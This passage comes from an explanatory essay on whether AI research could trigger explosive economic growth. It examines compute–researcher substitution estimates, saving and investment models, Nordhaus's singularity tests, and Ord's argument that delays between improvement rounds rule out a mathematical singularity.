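where w is the cost of a researcher and p is the price of a unit of computing. If σ is 2, making computing 1 per cent cheaper relative to researchers leads the company to use about 2 per cent more of it per researcher.

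The data consist of 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers come from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees. Some wages come from company accounts and others from job advertisements and salary websites. The price of computing is the rent for the chips each company was probably using. The only source on research computing was a press report about OpenAI in 2024, so the study assumes that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training.

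The first version uses raw computing power as the input. The second uses the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, so the same chips provide fewer experiments as models grow. The only change to the regression is an added control for the computing power used in training.

| Data used | σ for raw computing power | σ for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
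| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The estimated elasticity of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the lowest value this model allows. If the elasticity were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

A hypothetical company shows how the same history can give both answers. Its wages stay flat while computing becomes ten times cheaper. The computing used to train its largest model grows 1,000-fold, as does its research computing, while its research staff grows 2.5-fold. Computing per researcher therefore rises 400-fold after a tenfold fall in price. This suggests a σ of about 2.6, and the company seems to be buying more of something because it got cheaper. But a full-size experiment now costs 100 times as much, and the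 company runs only 60% fewer of them per researcher. This suggests a σ of about 0.2, and the company seems to be paying heavily for something it can't do without.

Whitfill and Wu give a reason to distrust the first version. If raw computing power were the right input, controlling for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate. They also note that much of the variation comes from companies scaling up their training over time. A company that bought chips because larger models worked better would appear to be replacing researchers with computing power. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 in the last row is on the other side of the threshold.

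The second version has a worse problem with its data. If research computing is always a third of training computing, the number of full-size experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Because the regression also controls for training computing, research computing drops out, and the estimate depends only on how staff numbers moved with wages and chip prices, which is very little evidence for a conclusion about experiments. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

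History gives some reason to doubt that σ is very low for raw computing power. Computing power per researcher has grown enormously since 2014. If computing power and researchers were strong complements, researchers would have become the scarce input long ago and extra chips would have been nearly worthless, yet companies kept buying them. This argument is much weaker if the relevant input is full-size experiments, because each one needed more computing power as models grew.

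### Can better software make experiments cheaper?

So far E has been fixed, but Forethought points out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in software lets the same chips run e per cent more useful experiments, with e between 0 and 1. When σ is below 1, research input eventually grows only as fast as the experiments do, so growth explodes if

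e × r > 1

If e is 1, r has to be above 1, the same threshold as with no bottleneck. If e is 0.5, r has to be above 2. With the λ and β that Chan and colleagues use for their forecast, r is about 1.39, so e has to be above 0.72. To meet that condition, software that let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers would also have to let them run at least 65 per cent more useful experiments.

In Whitfill and Wu's second version, e is zero. A better algorithm makes experiments and the frontier model more efficient in the same proportion. If the company uses that gain to train a more capable model with as much computing as before, a full-size test still takes the same number of chips. The company could instead train an equally capable model with fewer chips, which would leave more chips for tests. That would improve efficiency for a while without making the model more capable, and the company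 could later use the gains to train a better one.

Researchers can also learn from smaller models. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, the same chips can run a thousand times as many experiments. A fixed advantage raises the ceiling once but does not change the condition for an explosion. To change that condition, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small tests. Chan and colleagues think this is plausible, since developers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones. Better researchers might also choose their experiments more carefully, or find improvements that need no experiment.

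Some of the best ideas may look unimpressive in a small test. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains in big training runs but relatively small ones in runs that use little computing power. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports research at the University of Chicago's XLab that found the algorithms that help most at scale also take the most computing power to find and validate. Improvements that take little computing power to check, such as faster code for running a model, may run out sooner. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already uses 50 per cent of the chips' capacity, and so can at most double in speed.

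Their paper also suggests why this history may be too pessimistic a guide to progress with a fixed supply of chips. Companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to keep scaling up. If they stopped, they would have more reason to look for ideas that work at their current scale, and full-size tests would stop getting larger. I think this is a good reason to expect some progress with fixed chips, but it doesn't show that the computing power needed for each experiment would fall fast enough to keep progress accelerating.

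### What the laboratories reported in 2026

OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and reached a record in August. OpenAI's supply of computing power also grew significantly, so the rise does not by itself show that agents can get around a shortage. The company calls computing power a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks diminish.

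The share of research computing that the agents use is also unclear. The hundredfold rise reported in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) means the share must have started at 1 per cent or less, but it could now be almost anything. If it is large, agents may already be leaving fewer chips for experiments.

OpenAI unintentionally provided more informative evidence on 7 August, when it restricted work on its new model, Astra, to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the training work OpenAI analysed. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power. Researchers evidently had other uses ready for the chips, as one would expect if computing power were scarce. Some experiments could apparently move from one model to another, though OpenAI's figures don't show whether the replacements were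 as useful.

Estimates differ on how much AI progress would speed up if researchers worked faster. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace would take a productivity gain of about fortyfold, ten times the roughly fourfold gain its staff had reported. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessing that a gain of about fivefold would be enough. If σ is 1, Redwood's guess implies that progress rises with the 0.43 power of research labour, and Anthropic's estimate implies a power of only 0.19. For an explosion, that power would have to be larger than β, which is 1.01 in Chan and colleagues' forecast. Neither estimate of the required gain is much help in estimating σ itself, because a single speed-up can't separate a low elasticity from a large weight on experiments.

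### How to test for a bottleneck

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and computing power. Using AI agents in place of extra people would make the trial cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, or with both.

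Doubling is too small a change to reveal much. The next table shows how much research would speed up with more researchers and the same computing power for experiments, assuming equal weights and λ = 1.

| Researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | No limit | No limit |

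No manager could distinguish the columns using only the first row. The range over which the elasticity is measured also has to match the claim. A company that employs thousands of researchers might run millions of AI researchers, so an elasticity measured by doubling the number of researchers would have to hold over a change hundreds of times larger.

A flattening curve could mean that chips are the bottleneck, but it could also mean that a hundred times as many agents are duplicating each other's work. The trial therefore needs one group with ten times the agents, another with ten times the experimental computing, and a third with both. If σ is 1, the third group's speed-up equals the product of the other two. If the third group does better than that, the inputs are complements and σ is below 1. If σ is 0.5, for example, increasing either input alone would speed up research 1.8 times, but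 increasing both would speed it up tenfold.

If σ turned out to be below 1, the company could repeat the trial on the same chips after improving its software, and measure how many more useful experiments the chips could run. If each 1 per cent improvement in software increased the number of useful experiments by less than 1/r per cent, that would indicate a bottleneck that stops an explosion.

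## Checking that people would save, invest and buy enough

More chips would ease a shortage of experiments, but somebody has to give up other spending to pay for them. Most growth models assume that people will. Aghion and colleagues use a constant investment rate throughout their chapter, and the loop gains in earlier sections rest on the same assumption. Households that chose how much to save might not save at a constant rate, and companies might stop investing if nobody wanted what the machines made.

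### What the investment share changes

Let s be the share of output that people invest, and suppose that research input rises in proportion to it. The hyperbolic equation becomes

dA/dt = csA^(1+ε)

If the share s is constant, the singularity comes at T = 1/(εcsA₀^ε). Halving the share doubles the wait, but any share above zero eventually gives a singularity. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, prove a more general version, in which the exponent determines whether there is a singularity and the constant in front affects only the date.

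If the share varies over time, the solution is

A^(−ε) = A₀^(−ε) − εc × (the sum of s over time)

so the singularity comes when the investment shares of all the years so far add up to a fixed total. Suppose that ε is 1 and that a constant share would produce a singularity in 50 years. If the share instead falls by 1 per cent a year, the singularity comes after about 69 years. If it falls by 3 per cent a year, all future investment adds up to only about 33 years' worth at the initial share. The total never reaches 50, so there is no singularity, and the level of ideas merely triples.

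People might also save a smaller share as they get richer. If s falls by μ per cent whenever A rises by 1 per cent, the exponent on A becomes 1 + ε − μ, and the singularity disappears if μ is at least ε. If ε is 1, the share would have to halve every time A doubled to prevent the singularity, but if ε is 0.05, a fall of 3.4 per cent per doubling would be enough. Saving behaviour therefore matters most when the loop gain is only just above 1.

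The share of output that people save also affects how fast the economy grows before any singularity. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy in which technology doesn't improve but people can build AI workers. If an AI worker costs $15,000, output grows by more than 30 per cent a year as long as people save at least 20 per cent of it, which is in line with past saving in Western countries. If an AI worker costs twice as much, they have to save 32 per cent for the same growth.

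### How a household decides

Investing means consuming less today in order to consume more later. A household has the balance right when one more unit of consumption is worth the same to it either way:

C₀^(−θ) = e^(−ρt) R_t C_t^(−θ)

Economists call this the Euler equation. C₀ is consumption per person today, and C_t is consumption per person t years from now. R_t is what one unit invested today will grow to by then. ρ measures impatience. If ρ is 1 per cent, people value next year's satisfaction about 1 per cent less than today's. θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much when θ is 1 and a quarter when θ is 2.

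With a constant interest rate i, the equation simplifies to

growth rate of consumption = (i − ρ)/θ

If ρ is 1 per cent and θ is 2, people plan for their consumption to grow by 2 per cent a year when the interest rate is 5 per cent, and by 20 per cent a year when it is 41 per cent.

People who expect explosive growth to make them far richer have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will mean little to them by then. But each dollar they invest will also turn into many more dollars, which gives them a reason to save more.

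Trammell and Korinek show that under standard preferences the second effect is strong enough to keep the explosion going. In the economy where machines make all the goods (Y = AK), the interest rate equals A. If A grows at a steady rate, R_t grows faster than exponentially. The Euler equation then requires consumption to grow faster than exponentially too, which is possible only if output does. Suppose the interest rate starts at 5 per cent and rises by 2 per cent of its value each year, with ρ and θ as before. After a century, consumption would be about 1,800 times as high, compared with 7.4 times if the rate had stayed at 5 per cent.

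One can also solve for the share that people save. In this economy it approaches 1/θ for any θ above 1, so people with a θ of 2 end up saving half their income, and people with a θ of 10 save a tenth. If a small, fixed share of the machines also does all the research, growth becomes hyperbolic and the saving share settles at

(1+β)/((1+β+λ)θ)

With λ = 1, β = 3.1 and θ = 2, that is about 40 per cent. So the usual assumption of a constant share is a reasonable approximation here, even though the household is free to choose the share.

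Trammell and Korinek's argument fails if θ rises without limit, and fast enough, as people get richer. Suppose every additional $10,000 of yearly consumption halves the value of the next dollar. Doubling consumption from $10,000 to $20,000 then halves that value, while doubling it from $1 million to $2 million divides it by 2^100. In an economy where machines make everything and technology improves at a steady rate, people with these preferences eventually stop adding machines, so output grows only as fast as technology and doesn't explode. Economists have little evidence about preferences at a thousand times today's income, so nobody can rule out such preferences.

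These models also use a single household to represent everyone, but automation would move income from some people to others. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly off capital save more than people who live off wages, so a falling labour share could raise saving. They also cite models in which impatient retirees own most of the capital, in which case saving could fall.

### Would anyone want so much output?

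A common objection is that machines cannot keep producing more if people have all they want, or if workers without wages can't afford to buy the output. This objection combines several different problems, only one of which would stop machines from producing more.

| Situation | Output of machines | Measured GDP | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| People want nothing beyond a certain level, and invest only in order to consume | Stops growing | Stops growing | Reaches its maximum |
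| More is always better, but utility has a ceiling | Can explode | Can explode | Approaches the ceiling |
| Spending shifts to services that people want from people | Can explode | Grows about as slowly as those services | Limited by those services |
| Owners of machines reinvest nearly everything | Can explode | Can explode | Hardly rises |

The economist John Maynard Keynes raised the possibility of satiation in 1930, when he expected technology to solve the economic problem and leave people wondering how to fill their leisure. Almost a century later, Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, finds no sign that people have had enough goods or leisure. New products are one reason, since a person with enough horses may still want a car.

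Bounded utility is a much weaker condition than satiation. With θ at 2, utility is −1/C, which can never rise above zero. Increasing consumption tenfold takes people 90 per cent of the way to that ceiling, and all later growth, even if infinite, can add at most the remaining tenth. But each extra unit of consumption still adds some utility, and the high return on investment makes up for how little it adds. The economy in the previous example explodes even though its household has these preferences.

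Preferences for human services are more likely to matter in practice. Trammell and Korinek cite Korinek's conjecture that people will still want other people for childcare, sport, the arts and religious services, and to oversee AI. They add that people still spend money on horses and sailboats, though motor vehicles and motorboats replaced most of them long ago. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between these services and machine-made goods is 0.5. When machine-made goods are plentiful, doubling their quantity makes an extra one worth only a quarter as much, as it does when θ is 2. People would therefore still invest about half of what the machines made, and the number of machines would keep growing.

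As with weak links in production, that growth would hardly appear in GDP. If goods account for 1 per cent of spending, doubling their quantity every year adds only about 1 percentage point to growth. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell warns that real GDP "is not a quantity". It would be a poor measure of how many robots and chips such an economy could produce, but a better measure of how much its consumers had gained.

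If the elasticity were exactly 1, people would notice much more of the growth. In Trammell and Korinek's example, machines reproduce without human help, but making consumer goods takes both machines and people, with an exponent of α on machines. Consumption then grows at α times the growth rate of machines. If α is one third and the number of machines grows by 50 per cent a year, consumption grows by about 17 per cent a year, and workers in the consumer sector still receive two thirds of its income.

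Reinvestment answers the worry that workers without wages couldn't buy the output. A company that buys robots to build more robots is a customer too, and GDP counts its purchases as investment. The loop can therefore run without mass consumption. The Euler equation gives no reason for owners to behave like this, since its household saves only in order to consume later. They would need some other motive, such as power or competition with rivals. The result would be an economy with enormous physical capabilities that did little for most people. (All these models assume that prices adjust until everything sells, so they cannot show whether the transition would cause a recession.)

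### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus asks whether either consumer demand or production is moving the American economy towards a singularity, which he defines for practical purposes as growth above 20 per cent a year.

The effect of demand can be seen in an economy with two products, information and handicrafts, in which only information gets cheaper quickly. If consumers then spend a larger share of their money on information, overall growth rises towards the information sector's rate. If they spend a smaller share, growth falls towards the handicraft sector's rate, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. Demand alone can't produce a singularity, because the economy can never grow faster than its fastest sector.

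Nordhaus compared prices and spending in 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 to 2012 to see whether spending shifted toward the categories that became cheaper. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed the growth of consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information services and equipment as a group were an exception, since their share rose while their prices fell. But the six sectors in that group showed no consistent pattern individually.

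On the supply side, companies replace labour with information capital, such as computers and software. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is above 1, capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent and growth accelerates without limit. In Nordhaus's simulation, the elasticity is 1.25 and capital becomes 10 per cent more productive each year. Growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages also rise rapidly, even though workers' share of income approaches zero.

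Nordhaus derived six tests from this model.

| Test | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, and hard to tell apart from it | Ambiguous |
| Accelerating productivity growth | Peaked in the 1950s | Negative |
| Rising capital share of income | Up by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | Slow fall since 1960 | Negative |
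| Rising share of information capital | Rising, mostly because of intellectual property | Positive |
| Fast productivity growth that official figures miss | No broad sign of it outside information technology | Negative |

In the simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80 per cent. If the trend since 2000 continued in a straight line, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, plus or minus 20 years. The share of information capital would take more than a century to reach the same level. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

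The tests are better at showing that no explosion has begun than at dating a future one. The capital share does not rise in a straight line in Nordhaus's own simulation, and a straight-line projection cannot capture AI suddenly learning to do many more jobs. The fourth test may even be backwards, because if machines make everything, output is AK, so capital per unit of output falls as A rises.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* drops that test for this reason. It keeps three of Nordhaus's tests and adds others, for a total of 12 indicators. As of 1 July 2026, the lab rated six of them neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence. It found no decisive evidence overall, and growth in output and productivity was still normal. The two indicators rated strong were capital's share of income and the share of software and research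 in the capital stock. Both have long been rising, and because the lab compares each indicator with its 2010 level, a steady rise can earn a strong rating without any recent acceleration. The newer data therefore support Nordhaus's verdict, though they would give little warning of an explosion that began inside AI companies.

Interest rates could give an earlier signal, because people who expect to be much richer want to borrow more and save less. With θ at 2, the Euler equation implies that if everyone expected consumption to grow by 20 per cent a year instead of 2, the real interest rate would be 36 percentage points higher. The lab found ten-year real rates in the United States somewhat high, but not clearly outside their historical range. So bond investors do not seem to expect explosive growth within ten years. They could be wrong, or some could expect the gains to go to other people.

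### When inventions become obsolete too soon

Even if savers are willing to lend, companies will pay for research only if they expect to profit from it. In many models an inventor earns a profit until somebody comes up with something better, a process economists call creative destruction. Let π be the yearly profit, i the interest rate and x the chance per year that a rival's invention takes over. The invention is then worth

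π/(i + x)

If it earns $20 million a year and the interest rate is 5 per cent, it is worth $133 million when x is 10 per cent, but only $67 million when x is 25 per cent. A company that had to spend $100 million on the research would go ahead only in the first case.

Trammell and Korinek point out that a lack of investment in innovation can prevent explosive growth even when it is technically possible. Ever faster innovation would shorten each inventor's monopoly towards zero, so nobody would pay to develop new inventions. Models that include this effect often assume that capital is the only input to research, which amounts to full automation, and still predict steady growth.

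In the appendix to their chapter, Aghion and colleagues describe a case in which automation slows growth. An innovation takes two steps, and AI speeds up only one of them. As Trammell and Korinek explain, this shortens the monopoly that rewards success at the other step, which still needs people. Fewer companies then invest in that step, and innovation slows overall. Aghion and colleagues say that AI could even end growth this way.

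How much this matters depends on the cost of research. In the example above, research that costs $100 million pays only if x is below 15 per cent. If AI cut the cost to $10 million, the research would still pay even with rivals replacing the invention almost twice a year. Profits may also grow with the economy. The problem is most serious when machines make inventions obsolete faster but the human step stays just as expensive.

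Governments could also pay for the human step or grant longer patents. An AI company that uses its own discoveries to speed up its next round of research benefits from them even if competitors soon catch up. Creative destruction is therefore a reason to doubt that markets would finance an explosion in every industry, but a weaker reason to doubt one inside a few large AI companies.

### How much a model would invest, and how much companies do

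*GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy by Ege Erdil and others at Epoch AI, calculates investment instead of assuming it. An imaginary planner divides output between consumption, chips, AI research and other capital to maximize the value of a representative household's consumption over time. More chips and better software let AI do more tasks. Expanding the capital stock quickly costs extra, so the planner can't build everything at once.

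Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 per cent of world output. The planner invests this much because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward by even a few years is worth a great deal. In the model, world output grows by more than 20 per cent a year once AI can do about 30 per cent of tasks, but growth above 30 per cent requires it to do roughly 50 to 70 per cent. These results allow for weak links, with a σ of about 0.6.

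Potlogea and Ho then made investment less attractive. Letting companies capture only part of the benefits of their research hardly changed investment in 2025. Adding a 50 per cent chance that AI could never do more than 30 per cent of tasks lowered that investment to about 15 per cent of world output. With both changes, and with workers unable to move to new tasks, output still grew by 12 per cent a year when AI could do 40 per cent of tasks.

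Actual investment is far lower. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* summarises a paper that puts capital spending by the five largest cloud-computing companies at about $380 billion in 2025, $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027. The 2027 figure would be about 19 per cent of all private fixed investment in the United States, but only about 1 per cent of world output. GATE's planner would have invested about 66 times as much in 2025 as the five companies did. The spending figures leave out other companies and include some spending unrelated to AI, but neither could account for much of that gap.

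Potlogea and Ho suggest several explanations for the gap, including expected regulation or taxes, uncertainty about the cost of robots, and mistakes in the model. They take it as some evidence that the world is investing too little. That inference is weak, because the same default run predicts growth of 23 per cent in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. If the model is wrong about how soon AI will raise output, it is also wrong about how much investment would have been worthwhile in 2025.

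The paper in the Windfall Trust's brief works in the opposite direction, from the companies' spending to the growth that would justify it. In its model, companies build data centres because they expect sudden jumps in productivity, and average growth rises from 2 to 7 per cent a year. Seven per cent would be extraordinary for a rich country, but it is far below the 20 per cent in Nordhaus's definition.

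Spending by the five companies roughly doubles between 2025 and 2026, while world output grows by only a few per cent. Nearly all of the increase therefore comes from a rising share of output, and is not evidence that the economic loop has started. If spending kept doubling every year, it would reach GATE's $25 trillion in about five years, but its share of output cannot rise for ever. Once the share levels off, spending on chips can grow only as fast as output. Investment would then speed up further only if AI had made the rest of the economy grow faster.

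## Allowing for the time each round of improvement takes

In the equations so far, every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, somebody has to train the better model, or make and install the better chip, before it can help with the next one. Ord argues that this delay makes a singularity much harder to reach than the usual equation suggests. The argument starts with Type I explosions, in which growth accelerates for ever without reaching a singularity.

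### How long it takes to reach infinity

The usual equation makes the speed of progress equal to A raised to a constant power. A more general law lets the speed depend on A in any way at all:

dA/dt = f(A)

Here f has to be positive at every level, so that A keeps rising. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and the whole climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity takes

T = ∫ dA/f(A)

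If this integral has a finite value, A passes every finite level before time T. If it diverges, there is no such time.

| f(A) | Time to climb from A₀ to A | As A rises without limit |
|---|---|---|
| A | log A − log A₀ | Grows without limit |
| A log A | log log A − log log A₀ | Grows without limit, but very slowly |
| A (log A)² | 1/log A₀ − 1/log A | Approaches 1/log A₀ |
| A^(1+ε) | (A₀^(−ε) − A^(−ε))/ε | Approaches 1/(εA₀^ε) |

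The second row is the earlier example of a Type I explosion. Starting from 10, A passes 10^100 after 4.6 units of time and reaches a million digits after 13.8, but it is always finite. The integral converges for every power law with an exponent above 1, so anyone who uses a power law assumes that accelerating growth leads to a singularity.

Ord gives one way A log A could arise. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each becomes slightly more productive as the others make discoveries, output per researcher might rise with log A. Kurzweil preferred the same equation in 2003 because it avoids infinity. But Ord concedes that this growth is easy to disrupt. If ideas get even slightly harder to find, the equation becomes A^(1−β) log A, and growth eventually slows. So the first step alone is a weak objection to the standard model.

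A measured exponent can prove little about whether growth will explode. Jafari and colleagues use the same integral condition, and propose testing for runaway growth by estimating how much faster improvement gets when capability, A, rises by 1 per cent. If the speed of improvement follows A log A, the figure is 1.14 per cent when A is 1,000. If it follows A (log A)², the figure is also 1.14 per cent when A is a million, but only this second law leads to a singularity. Whether the integral converges depends on how the speed of improvement behaves at levels of A that nobody has reached, so Ord treats an exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion.

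The choice of measure can also create an infinity. An AI system that gets 99.9 per cent of tasks right makes an average of one mistake per thousand tasks. If it gets everything right, the average number of tasks between mistakes becomes infinite. Ord warns that METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, behaves somewhat like this. It could become infinite while the system still lacked creativity or could not do harder kinds of work.

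### When progress comes in rounds

The second step is to divide progress into rounds, in which one AI system helps build the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If the first round takes T₁, the second T₂ and so on, A reaches a singularity if, and only if, two conditions hold:

1. The durations T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
2. The gains from all the rounds together carry A past every finite level.

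If the durations add up to infinity, only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If the durations have a finite total but the gains do not carry A past every level, A stays below some limit even after infinitely many rounds. When both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish before a fixed date, and A has passed every level by then.

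If each round of improvement takes at least some fixed time, A cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large the gain per round. For example, if each round takes a month and squares A, then A grows from 2 to a number with more than 1,200 digits in a year, and its doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero. But A is still finite after those 12 rounds, and would be after 120 or 1,200.

Conversely, a singularity doesn't need large gains. Ord compares two cases, which start here from A = 1 with a first round of one month. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n months and multiplies A by 2^A. The durations add up to infinity, so there is no singularity. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to A. The durations add up to about 101 months, so there is a singularity. Yet A passes 2,000 in under two months on the first path, while on the second it is about 460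 one month before the singularity. The theorem correctly distinguishes the two cases, but the first is far more worrying for anyone concerned about rapid change.

### Solomonoff's example, with and without a floor

Solomonoff's 1985 model of AI researchers who improve their own computers gives a simple example of shrinking rounds. Suppose that AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is

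2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

This assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of research. If later doublings took more, the rounds would shrink more slowly or even get longer, as in Forethought's toy model.

Moravec later found that the total time can be finite even if computer speeds don't grow exponentially. If the nth round ran n² times as fast as the first, all the rounds together would take about 3.3 years. If it ran only n times as fast, the total would grow without limit.

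Now suppose that no round can take less than a month.

| Round | Ends without a floor (months) | Ends with a one-month floor (months) | Speed compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 2 times |
| 2 | 36 | 36 | 4 times |
| 3 | 42 | 42 | 8 times |
| 4 | 45 | 45 | 16 times |
| 5 | 46.5 | 46.5 | 32 times |
| 6 | 47.25 | 47.5 | 64 times |
| 7 | 47.6 | 48.5 | 128 times |
| 20 | Just under 48 | 61.5 | About 1 million times |

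A one-month minimum for each round makes no difference in the first five rounds. The sixth would otherwise take about three weeks but instead takes a month, as does every later round. Computer speed then doubles every month, which is ordinary exponential growth.

Ord considers a similar sequence plausible for AI. Growth would accelerate while machines replaced people and rounds got shorter, then settle into a much faster exponential. This assumes each round multiplies A by the same factor. If the factor kept rising, growth would keep accelerating despite a floor on round length, but it would not reach a singularity.

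### Is research really divided into rounds?

The theorem doesn't depend on progress coming in steps, with one round ending before the next starts. It can therefore apply to AI companies, which run many overlapping projects and make small improvements all the time.

Li and colleagues show this with two models. In one, improvements are separate events that happen at random times. If each improvement doubles the level of software, and the exponents and first doubling time come from Chan and colleagues' forecast, the model reaches a singularity after 19 months on average, the same as when progress is continuous. This can happen because nothing in the model stops the waits between improvements from shrinking towards zero.

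In the other, progress is continuous, but software takes a fixed time D to go into use:

dA/dt = cA(t)^(1−β) A(t−D)^λ

Research effort now depends on the software that existed D months earlier, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the current software level, A. If D is three months, the software that will do the research over the next three months already exists, so A can rise only by a finite amount in that period. The same reasoning applies to each later three-month period, which rules out a singularity at any date, however large r is.

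The threshold is still r = 1, above which growth accelerates without limit. In the long run, log A is multiplied by r every D months. With r at 1.386 and a delay of three months, log A doubles about every 6.4 months. Once growth has settled into this pattern, software that is a thousand times better than at the start becomes a million times better 6.4 months later, and a trillion times better 6.4 months after that.

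*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) finds the same limit in a model where an extra gain in capability feeds back after a delay. In each development cycle, that gain can grow at most by a factor equal to the strength of the feedback divided by how quickly research gets harder. This ratio corresponds to r. More staff or chips bring growth closer to the limit, but raising the limit requires a shorter cycle or stronger feedback.

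The objection is stronger if some improvements feed back almost immediately. Li and colleagues' proof does not cover a system with a second, instantaneous feedback loop. If such a loop could keep improving AI fast enough and without limit, a delay elsewhere would not prevent a singularity.

### Training a model, designing a chip, building a factory

An AI agent can complete a very short loop by rewriting its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. But the model inside stays the same, so Ord expects the gains to run out quickly. Such a loop could meet the condition on durations but fail the one on gains. Training a new model allows much larger gains but takes longer.

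Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more, and say there is no direct evidence on how much this would limit progress. They suggest that a company could reduce the delay by continuing to improve one model instead of training each new one from scratch, or by using more efficient methods to reach a given level of ability with less training.

Efficiency gains could in principle keep shortening rounds indefinitely, but a company has to choose between finishing sooner and training a better model. If efficiency doubles each round and the company splits the gain evenly between the two, each run takes 71 per cent as long as the last. If the first run took three months, all the runs together would take only about ten months, however many there were. But if testing each model always took a week, the company could complete at most 52 rounds a year. Ord also expects training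 time to reach a minimum.

Chips take even longer to improve. AI already helps design them, and much of that work happens on computers, so design could become much faster. Chan and colleagues say that manufacturing and construction cycles take years, but suggest that robots could eventually automate chip production. Ord estimates that it takes decades to develop a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technology that prints the most advanced chips.

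The time each round takes matters for the simulation of the whole economy that reached a singularity in six years. Its software loop was only at the threshold, so the explosion depended on feedback from chips and the rest of the economy. If a better chip took two years to design, make and install, only three rounds of chip improvement would fit into those six years.

Factories that build more factories face the same limit. If each one could build two more like itself in a year, their number would triple every year. Better designs could raise that figure from two to ten or a hundred, but the number of factories would stay finite as long as each took some minimum time to build.

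### Decades of progress in a year

AI progress could still be fast. In Solomonoff's example with the floor, computers eventually double in speed 12 times a year, up from once every two years at the start. Each year then brings as much progress as 24 years at the original pace, and Ord already considers 10 years of progress in one year dangerous.

Burtsev's simulations illustrate this with a six-month delay. Getting from roughly human-level AI to far more capable systems takes 72 years without AI feedback and less than half a year with the strongest feedback. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to show what the model can do, so these results are not forecasts, but they show that a compressed transition doesn't require infinitely short rounds. The tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues calculate doesn't require them either, as it takes only about 8.5 doublings of software.

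According to Wiblin's summary of a July 2026 interview, Ord thinks AI that improves itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he stresses the "probably". That judgement goes well beyond the theorem, which rules out a singularity under certain conditions but doesn't limit how much each round of improvement can achieve.

Ord suggests that governments find out how close AI research is to a floor by requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Release dates would be a poor substitute, because a company with overlapping projects could release a model every month and still need six months to turn one model's discoveries into a better successor.

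### Where the models stop applying

Finite resources would eventually end any of these paths. Ord represents this by subtracting from f(A) a term that is tiny at first but later cancels it, so that A levels off. In Burtsev's model, research gets harder as capability approaches a limit, so the feedback stops amplifying gains before progress ends. The limit might apply only to one type of chip, algorithm or training data, and a new approach could then raise it and start another period of acceleration. Once such a limit dominates, the two conditions for a singularity no longer apply, because both assume that A can rise forever. A floor on the length of a round may then make little difference. If computers in Solomonoff's example could become at most about a million times as fast as they were at the start, they would reach that limit just before the end of the fourth year without the one-month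 floor, and about 13 months later with it.

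## Turning uncertain parameters into a probability of explosive growth

Nobody knows exactly how large r is, how strong the bottlenecks are or how long a round takes, so a forecast of explosive growth has to be a probability. A forecaster first defines an event that will clearly either happen or not, then decides how likely each value of each uncertain parameter is. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value for every parameter according to those likelihoods, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The probability is the share of runs in which the event happens.

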